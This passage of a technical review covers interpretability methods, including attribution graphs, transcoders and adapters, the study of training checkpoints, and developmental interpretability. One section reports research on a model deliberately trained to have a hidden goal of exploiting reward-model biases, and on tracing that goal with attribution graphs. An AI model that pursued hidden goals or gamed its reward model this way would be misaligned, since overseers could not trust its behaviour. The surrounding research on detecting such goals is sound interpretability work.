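The persistent features mattered most in both models, although the intervals for the two broad groups overlap in the smaller model. Most of the persistent features were already present by step 1,000, when the smaller model's predictions were still poor. About a third were weakly active at step 0, so training seems to have strengthened some structure that was there by chance.

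If this result holds, two features that look alike in the finished model can differ in importance depending on their history during training. But the seed problem suggests another explanation. Separately trained autoencoders may find some features more reliably than others, and those could be the features that matter most to the model. These features would seem to persist because every autoencoder detected them, while less prominent features would seem to come and go.

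Stecher and colleagues predicted fairly well from activity at step 1,000 which features would persist, and one of the best predictors was how broadly a feature was active. That fits either explanation. They checked their results with new autoencoder seeds and longer training, but a more direct test would be to train many autoencoders on the final checkpoint alone and ablate the features that most of them find. If that raised the loss as much as ablating the persistent features did, the final weights would have been enough to identify the important features.

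## Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to a particular output, with connections showing how strongly each feature affected the others. A sparse autoencoder can find features, but it doesn't show how the model computes one from another. Anthropic introduced a method for tracing these connections in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Neither paper builds graphs from earlier checkpoints, although some of their conclusions are about what fine-tuning did to the model.

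### A readable substitute for the MLPs

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output instead of reproducing its own input. It can therefore stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

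$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors at every layer. It also penalises the total activity of the features, as in a sparse autoencoder.

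Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs much shorter. Models often repeat information across layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer finds a new copy of the feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions to produce what they call a replacement model. For the research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.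 The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

### Building a graph for one prompt

A substitute that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each head takes from each position. Also record the factors by which the model rescales its activations between layers. Hold all of these fixed.
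2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the predicted one.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature, input token and error term on later features and on the output.
4. Prune the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features that play similar roles, and label the groups.
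6. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the error terms guarantee that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

The frozen attention and rescaling make the third step simple, because every direct effect is now linear. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its effect on a target $t$ is

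$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's total input, before its threshold, is the sum of these effects. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 2, and if the other sources contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the total is 3.

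Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate $M_{ts}$, the share of $t$'s total input that comes from $s$, ignoring plus and minus signs. They then add up the influence of routes of every length:

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots$$

$M$ covers direct connections, $M^2$ covers two-step routes, and so on. The default pruning thresholds, both chosen by hand, keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 connections. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses thresholds of 80% and 95%.

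Pruned graphs can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers combine features that play the same role in the prompt. Three features for different uses of the word "digital", for example, might all matter only because the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping but found no method that worked well enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

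A graph built this way explains one output on one prompt, whereas the indirect object identification circuit describes how GPT-2 small performs a whole task, based on results averaged over many sentences.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

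In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, these two groups activated "say Austin" features. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

To test the two-step route, the researchers changed groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
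| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The swap is the most convincing of these tests because the model gave the specific new answer they had predicted. Random damage could easily stop the model from outputting "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it output "Sacramento".

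The changes in other features are weaker evidence. The researchers alter the selected features, hold the MLP outputs fixed at the resulting values up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers respond. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is also frozen, this procedure nearly guarantees the direct effects shown in a graph, because it uses the same fixed weights as the graph. A drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" is therefore expected. The more informative test is whether the effects continue through later steps to the answer.

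The interventions also went beyond switching features off, because researchers often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value to change the output. The experiment shows that the model can reach its answer through Texas, but it doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on that route rather than the shortcut.

### How faithful the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The studies are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not that they are typical.

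Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the actual effect was 0.72. This supports using a graph to decide which connections to investigate.

The replacement model matches the original less closely over more layers. When the researchers made the same small change in the 18-layer model and in its corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The effects then differed more with each layer, especially in size. A single connection in a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain, unless an intervention has tested the whole chain.

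### Conclusions about fine-tuning without earlier weights

No claim in the table uses checkpoints under the deletion test. The last two claims are about how training changed the model, so researchers would need earlier weights to test them properly.

| Claim about the model | Main evidence | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku can reach "Austin" through Texas | Graph, suppression and the California swap | Unused |
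| Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line | Graph and interventions at the preceding line break | Unused |
| Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and separately finding its last digit | Graph and suppression of each route | Unused |
| Fine-tuning joined separate concepts of harm into a general concept of harmful requests | Connections between features and the kinds of text that activate them | Unused, but needed for a direct test |
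| Fine-tuning tied a hidden goal to a model's role as an assistant | Features active in dialogues, plus knowledge of how the model was trained | Unused, but needed for a direct test |

None of the case studies compares a graph of the pretrained model with one of the finished model, though some of the evidence could give that impression. In their study of hallucination, Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku "operating as a base model". They gave it the incomplete sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without dialogue formatting, and it invented an answer, pickleball. When they asked about the same unknown person in a dialogue, it apologised for not knowing. Both responses came from the same fine-tuned weights, so the comparison shows the effect of the format. The pretrained model might have responded differently to either prompt.

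The refusal study has a similar complication. Haiku has features for specific dangers, which mostly activate on ordinary text. These feed into general "harmful request" features, which mostly activate in dialogues. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned about individual dangers in pretraining and that fine-tuning connected them.

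This hypothesis is reasonable, but a transcoder's training text is different from a model's training history. A transcoder trained only on ordinary text has little opportunity to learn about refusals, even if the model being studied refuses often. To find out what fine-tuning added, researchers would need to run the pretrained model on the same harmful requests.

The most detailed case involves a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often use a reward model to score a language model's responses during fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues trained their model on fictional documents about biases in reward models, then fine-tuned it to exploit some of those biases. It also began to exploit biases covered only in the documents, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

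Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same texts without dialogue formatting. Suppressing this and related features reduced the model's probability of beginning the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The transcoder was not trained on any dialogues, so it could not have learned the connection from examples of the biased behaviour.

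The researchers conclude that fine-tuning most likely created the link between the biases and the assistant role. This is plausible because they knew what the model was trained on at each stage, but the link could have formed earlier, during training on the documents. Checking the feature in the model just before fine-tuning would help distinguish these possibilities. Copies saved partway through fine-tuning could also show whether the link appeared before the model started exploiting biases it had not been trained to exploit. Lindsey and colleagues list the emergence of an assistant's goals during fine-tuning as an open question.

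### What the graphs leave out

Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an induction prompt in which "Aunt Sally" appears and a later sentence ends with "Aunt". Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it, which is the core of the induction mechanism Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021.

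Graphs from earlier checkpoints would have the same gap. They could show when the connection from "Sally" to the output appeared, but not how the matching developed. Prefix-matching scores would be more useful for that. Ameisen and colleagues propose tracing attention to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. This would need only the final weights.

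The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in dialogues, and features for familiar people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan may therefore omit the suppressed features. Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing that question with one about the unknown Michael Batkin.

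Comparing checkpoints could also help. If a feature is active on a prompt early in training and silent later, it may have been suppressed, much as Pythia first copied the repeated name in the naming task and later learned to suppress it. The feature may also have disappeared from the model. To tell the difference, researchers could ablate the suspected suppressors in the finished model and see whether the feature becomes active again.

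Error terms are harder to deal with because they affect later parts of the graph, but the method can't trace their origin or identify what they represent. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. An earlier checkpoint would have its own errors, and its computation might differ. Better transcoders for the final model would address the problem more directly.

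Transcoder errors could also mislead someone comparing checkpoints. If the transcoder is more accurate at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one, a mechanism that was already present at both may seem new.

Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. The sparsity penalty may encourage this, because it can be lower for one feature that writes to many layers than for a chain of features. If the model built up the chain gradually during training, graphs of its checkpoints might show only a single feature growing stronger.

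### Graphs of what fine-tuning changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used attribution graphs to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Their main example was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model its developers had fine-tuned to make it. Instead of training a transcoder to imitate each model's MLPs, they trained one to supply the difference:

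$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h) + T(h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after the attention step, $\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's MLP, and $T$ is the transcoder, called an adapter in the paper. Attention comes from the fine-tuned model. Every feature in $T$ therefore represents part of what fine-tuning changed in the MLPs, and researchers don't have to match features between two dictionaries.

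The difference was much simpler than the full computation. The adapters used an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. When Hu and colleagues put the original MLPs into the reasoning model without an adapter, its top prediction differed from the unmodified reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%.

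Hu and colleagues then studied why the reasoning model so often writes "Wait". In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, but "Wait" was still its most likely next word. If the model were checking its answer, the graph might have shown a connection to "Wait" from "70" or from features for checking or uncertainty. They found no meaningful connection of either kind among the adapter's features.

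The prediction depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words and on others active only on the formatting at the start of the dialogue. The hesitation features got most of their remaining input from the original model's own computation. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model to hesitate in response to information it already represented. The original MLPs might still do some checking that these graphs would not show.

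Hu and colleagues identified 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the adapter, and tested them by removing them or adding them:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without the 5,623 features | 0.5 |
| No adapter, plus formatting features only | 0.2 |
| No adapter, plus hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| No adapter, plus both kinds | 5.5 |

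Removing the features also cut response length by about half. Accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks but dropped from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. The tests support the graph's explanation of hesitation, but not the idea that hesitation is always useless.

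These findings compare only two end points, so they can't show whether the model began to hesitate before its answers improved, at the same time or afterwards. An adapter feature shows only that the MLPs now respond differently to some input, which the original model may already have represented. Adapter features also don't explain changes to attention.

### Graphs across a training run

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that builds attribution graphs at several checkpoints from one training run. The survey by Barez and colleagues discusses learning dynamics and circuits in replacement models in separate chapters.

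One obstacle is the time it takes to train the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a type of processor used for AI. At that rate, training one for each of 20 checkpoints would take about 4,200 hours. Training one for each of the 154 checkpoints of a similarly sized Pythia model would take more than 32,000 hours. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that cross-layer transcoders are scarce even for finished models. Computing the graphs themselves is much faster. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), each graph took seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model.

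Separate transcoders for each checkpoint would also make the graphs hard to compare, because different random seeds can produce different features. Researchers could instead train one transcoder on many checkpoints, as others have done with crosscoders, or use adapters to describe how each checkpoint differs from the first. Either approach would have to distinguish changes in the model from changes in how well the transcoder fits it.

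Rhyme planning would be a good first subject to study across training. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote the next line. When Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, the new line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They ask whether this kind of planning emerges with scale or during training, and whether it appears abruptly.

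Researchers can study the effect of scale by comparing finished models of different sizes, but studying the effect of training requires checkpoints. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a test for rhyme planning that researchers could repeat at each checkpoint. The test requires that the model represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that this representation affect what it writes. If the model met the first condition thousands of training steps before the second, it would have learned to anticipate a rhyme before it learned to write towards one.

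## Cases where earlier checkpoints changed the interpretation

Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture, and some language models contain attention heads that follow the grammar of a sentence. Both look important in a finished network. Researchers who studied them during training found that the neurons matter mostly at the start, but found stronger evidence that the heads are important. Naomi Saphra uses both examples to argue that interpretability researchers should pay much more attention to training history.

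### The argument from evolution

*Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, The Gradient, 2023) compares interpreting only a finished model to explaining an animal's traits without evolution. A structure in the model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the model used it early in training and then stopped. It may also be a side effect that never helped. Or it may have been a precondition for another structure, as simple light sensing was for complex eyes, or have competed with one. Finding the structure at the end of training doesn't show which of these happened.

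Ablation doesn't settle whether a structure is important either. Saphra's concern about entangled components applies to vestigial structures too, because removing one can still damage the model and make the structure look important. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she adds that ablation may also make a structure look unimportant when the model needed it to reach its final solution.

In one example from her own research, her co-authors trained text classifiers with many random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had become trapped in separate basins, which are regions of low loss, but one cluster might have contained slower models that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, so training could get trapped,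 although some other models moved to the better cluster.

Saphra concedes that some claims don't need training history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when a certain property is present, or that some information is accessible inside a model. Saphra also concedes that causal claims need interventions, which watching a model train can't replace.

Much of the best-known work makes claims about a finished network, for example, that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly or that a small network adds by rotation. These claims would be true whatever the network's training history. Saphra's objection applies when a researcher also claims that a structure exists because the model needs it, or makes claims about other stages of training. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation confirmed at one checkpoint may not hold at another. This happens when Pythia ranks the wrong name higher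 early in training, and when in-context learning fades with further training.

She advises repeating an analysis at several checkpoints, which she says takes very little extra work. That is true of a simple probe or ablation, but not of attribution graphs, which need newly trained transcoders.

### Neurons that respond to one class

Researchers measure how strongly a neuron favours one class with a selectivity index:

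$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Ablation studies had produced conflicting results on whether selective neurons matter. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that ablation tests how removing a neuron affects a trained network, not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Ablation can also understate a neuron's importance when other neurons do the same job.

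They instead retrained image classifiers with an extra term in the loss that rewarded or penalised average selectivity. The table shows what happened when they reduced it:

| Network and dataset | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
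| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | By a factor of 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | By a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5% |

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, and at one strong setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. The researchers also checked whether penalizing selectivity had only shifted it from single neurons to combinations of neurons. It had not, since even the most selective combinations they could find became less selective.

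These experiments left open why networks learn selective neurons at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off, but in the last layers it stayed high.

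In the finished network's early and middle layers, ablating the most selective neurons did less damage than ablating neurons at random. Repeating the test at earlier epochs showed that ablating selective neurons did more damage near the start of training than later. This is only modest evidence that the neurons were once important, because random ablation was more damaging at every epoch and the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers.

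The stronger evidence comes from suppressing selectivity at different times. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate. The same penalty applied from epoch 5 left it almost as accurate as normal, and starting at epoch 1 gave similar results. Selectivity therefore seems to matter mainly within the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the early network behaves almost like a linear one, so later layers can use class information from earlier layers as a crude shortcut.

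They describe early selectivity as essential to successful training, which is a little too strong, because the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs when they removed the penalty after the first few. By contrast, Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which poor data early in training caused permanent deficits. The strong penalty also skewed the network's early predictions towards some classes, so part of the harm may have come from disrupting training more generally.

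Penalty strength probably explains much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about whether suppressing selectivity from the start is harmful. Leavitt and Morcos got their best result with a penalty of strength 1. Ranadive and colleagues saw little effect at that strength, regardless of when the penalty began, and saw clear harm at 10 and 20.

Of the three networks that Leavitt and Morcos tested, only ResNet18 performed better when they prevented selective neurons from developing. In the last layers of ResNet-50, selective neurons remained more important than random ones throughout training. Later accounts have simplified these results. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing selective neurons from developing improves performance, and Biderman and colleagues write in their 2026 position paper that these neurons damage performance.

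Ablating neurons in the final network would have supported part of the same conclusion, that the finished network depends little on selective neurons outside its last layers. It could not have shown that these neurons helped early in training, or that a network trained with fewer of them could do better. Leavitt and Morcos showed the latter without checkpoints, by comparing networks after training. But checkpoints were essential for discovering the early rise and fall in selectivity, which Ranadive and colleagues used to decide when to intervene.

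### Attention that follows grammar

Masked language models such as BERT learn to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of their attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, a pattern Saphra and her co-authors call syntactic attention structure. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" and another "nests" to "builds".

The evidence from finished models was mixed. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gradually removed heads from translation models and found that the specialised heads were the last to go. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. This suggests that specialised heads account for much of a model's performance, though results from translation models are only indirect evidence about BERT.

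*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately attention identified grammatical links in each of the 25 finished MultiBERTs models. This accuracy did not correlate significantly with the model's loss or with its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers correct sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" to incorrect ones like "These patients do respect himself".

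Chen and colleagues then trained BERT from three random seeds and tracked each run. Syntactic attention jumped at around step 20,000, at the start of a steep drop in loss. Just after syntactic attention levelled off, accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark began to rise quickly. This order is what one would expect if the model needed the attention pattern to learn grammar, but a shared cause could also have produced both.

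To test for causation, they added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between them in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives average results after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

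| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability and left BLiMP accuracy seven points lower. Promoting it made both the attention pattern and the grammatical improvement appear earlier. These results are much better evidence of a causal link than the order in which the two originally appeared.

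Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. Their results support a weaker claim, because the model trained with syntactic attention suppressed still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. They acknowledge that this model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned. Promoting syntactic attention didn't raise the final BLiMP score, so a moderate amount may be enough. If all 25 MultiBERTs models had more than that amount, this would also explain why they showed no correlation between syntactic attention and BLiMP score.

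It is also unclear what the penalty suppressed. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed model paid less attention to all nearby words, which might explain some of the damage to its grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention could have affected a related factor, but point out that grammar improved after syntactic attention appeared, even when they changed its timing. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would be a useful control.

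Surprisingly, briefly suppressing syntactic attention helped slightly, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Without syntactic attention, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant context. This strategy seems to compete with syntactic attention. If suppression continued well past step 6,000, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not occur, and the models did worst when the researchers ended suppression in the middle of the transition.

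Ablating the specialised heads in a finished BERT model might well have supported the same main conclusion, that syntactic attention matters for grammar. But it couldn't have shown whether the model needed those heads to learn grammar or had only come to depend on them, and it couldn't have revealed the competing strategy. Comparing models after training is enough to find the lower BLiMP score under suppression, but checkpoints are needed to show that attention and grammatical ability shifted together.

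Interventions on finished models can strengthen components as well as remove them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified three attention heads in Pythia's billion-parameter model and tested it on BLiMP sentences in which a word like "what" stands for a phrase missing later on. Accuracy improved or stayed the same. Entanglement can explain why removing a head does damage, but it is a less natural explanation for why strengthening one helps. The experiment still doesn't show whether the model needed those heads to learn the rule.

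### Describing a circuit and explaining it

Saphra also co-wrote the 2026 position paper, which broadens her argument into a research programme. In it, Biderman and colleagues complain that most work on circuits describes without explaining. They propose to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties from its training setup, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties. Researchers can already predict loss fairly well. Checkpoints from partway through a run are also better than smaller finished models at predicting what the final model will memorise.

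The paper answers four opposing views:

- **Engineering is enough.** Experiments and benchmarks have produced rapid progress without much theory. Biderman and colleagues agree, but argue that without theory developers can't anticipate failures or know which fixes will work at larger scales.
- **Networks are too complex or random for theory.** They reply that scaling laws and regularities in memorisation are already useful, and that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes.
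- **AI can automate the research.** They worry that this would produce better models without anyone understanding them.
- **Safety can't wait.** They accept that developers often need quick fixes after training, but argue that these fixes are brittle and don't prevent problems from arising.

The reply about safety is the most concrete, because changing the training can sometimes replace a later fix. Barez and colleagues describe a study that trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could remove knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous biology. But the four views leave out the one closest to Saphra's own concession, that a finished model is enough to answer many interpretability questions. Describing the finished model can also be a necessary first step, as it was for tracing how a network learned modular addition.

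The position paper also criticises studies of a single model, which raises the question of which findings carry over to other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads generally emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models, but their positions in the network varied more than their timing. Timing may therefore help researchers recognise the same mechanism in different models when its location differs. However, Trott measured only where the heads attended, which doesn't establish what they did.

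### The same behaviour from different training

How developers train a model can affect an interpretation even when nobody looks at checkpoints. Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unusual behaviour. Because the researchers already know the behaviour, they can check whether a method finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether the result depends on how researchers train the model to have that behaviour.

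The researchers trained 61 models of about a billion parameters, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, including fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on documents that contained the quirk, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into OLMo's original preference data and repeated its preference training.

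A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the realistic version's rate. They then applied four interpretability methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Success varied widely between models that behaved alike. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret using activation oracles or steering, but otherwise the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the quirk became substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and stayed about the same in four.

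Quirks were hardest to find in student models, which learned them from another model's responses. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in students and 5.6% in students of preference-trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data leave an easily detected trace because their style is unnatural, whereas students learn the quirk from more normal responses.

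The researchers compared only finished models, so these results concern the training recipe, not training history. Because the final weights of these models differ, a better interpretability method might find the quirk in all of them. But no method applied only to a finished BERT model can replace the experiment of training one without syntactic attention.

The models were small and their quirks harmless, and the realistic method changed only one stage of training. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to find in any case. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues traced with attribution graphs, because a goal that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find than one instilled deliberately. Training several models to have the same goal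 by different methods would show how much success in tracing it depends on the training method.

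## Developmental interpretability and its own results

Developmental interpretability is a research programme aimed at explaining neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others proposed it in 2023. Their case for studying training was much like Saphra's, but they also had a mathematical theory that might show what to measure. The programme's best-known experiments depend heavily on checkpoints, but several of its main tools need only one set of weights.

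### The founding claims

The founders expected much of a network's structure to form in phase transitions, with longer periods of gradual change in between. They thought researchers could detect these transitions and locate the parts of the network involved, so that interpretability researchers and safety evaluators would know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could prevent a dangerous ability from forming, or abort the training run. The founders claimed only that enough of what a network learns arises this way to make transitions a useful way to organise the research, not that all of it does.

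Developmental interpretability researchers had two main examples. One was the formation of induction heads, which coincides with a jump in in-context learning. The other was toy models of superposition, tiny networks that Nelson Elhage and others trained in 2022 to store more features than the networks have dimensions. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found that such networks move rapidly from one arrangement of features to another during training.

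### What the local learning coefficient measures

The mathematics behind developmental interpretability comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind, but classical statistics often assumes that different settings produce different predictions.

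The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss for every possible setting of the weights. It is degenerate at a point if some small changes to the weights there leave the loss the same. For example, if a network uses two weights only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the loss.

The local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, measures degeneracy by volume. Let $w^*$ be a low point in the landscape, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

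$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is another geometric quantity, equal to 1 in the examples below. A lower $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks more slowly and the landscape is more degenerate.

In a model with a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The "volume" is the width of this range, $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is ¼.

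| Loss allowed ($\epsilon$) | Width for $w^2$ | Width for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

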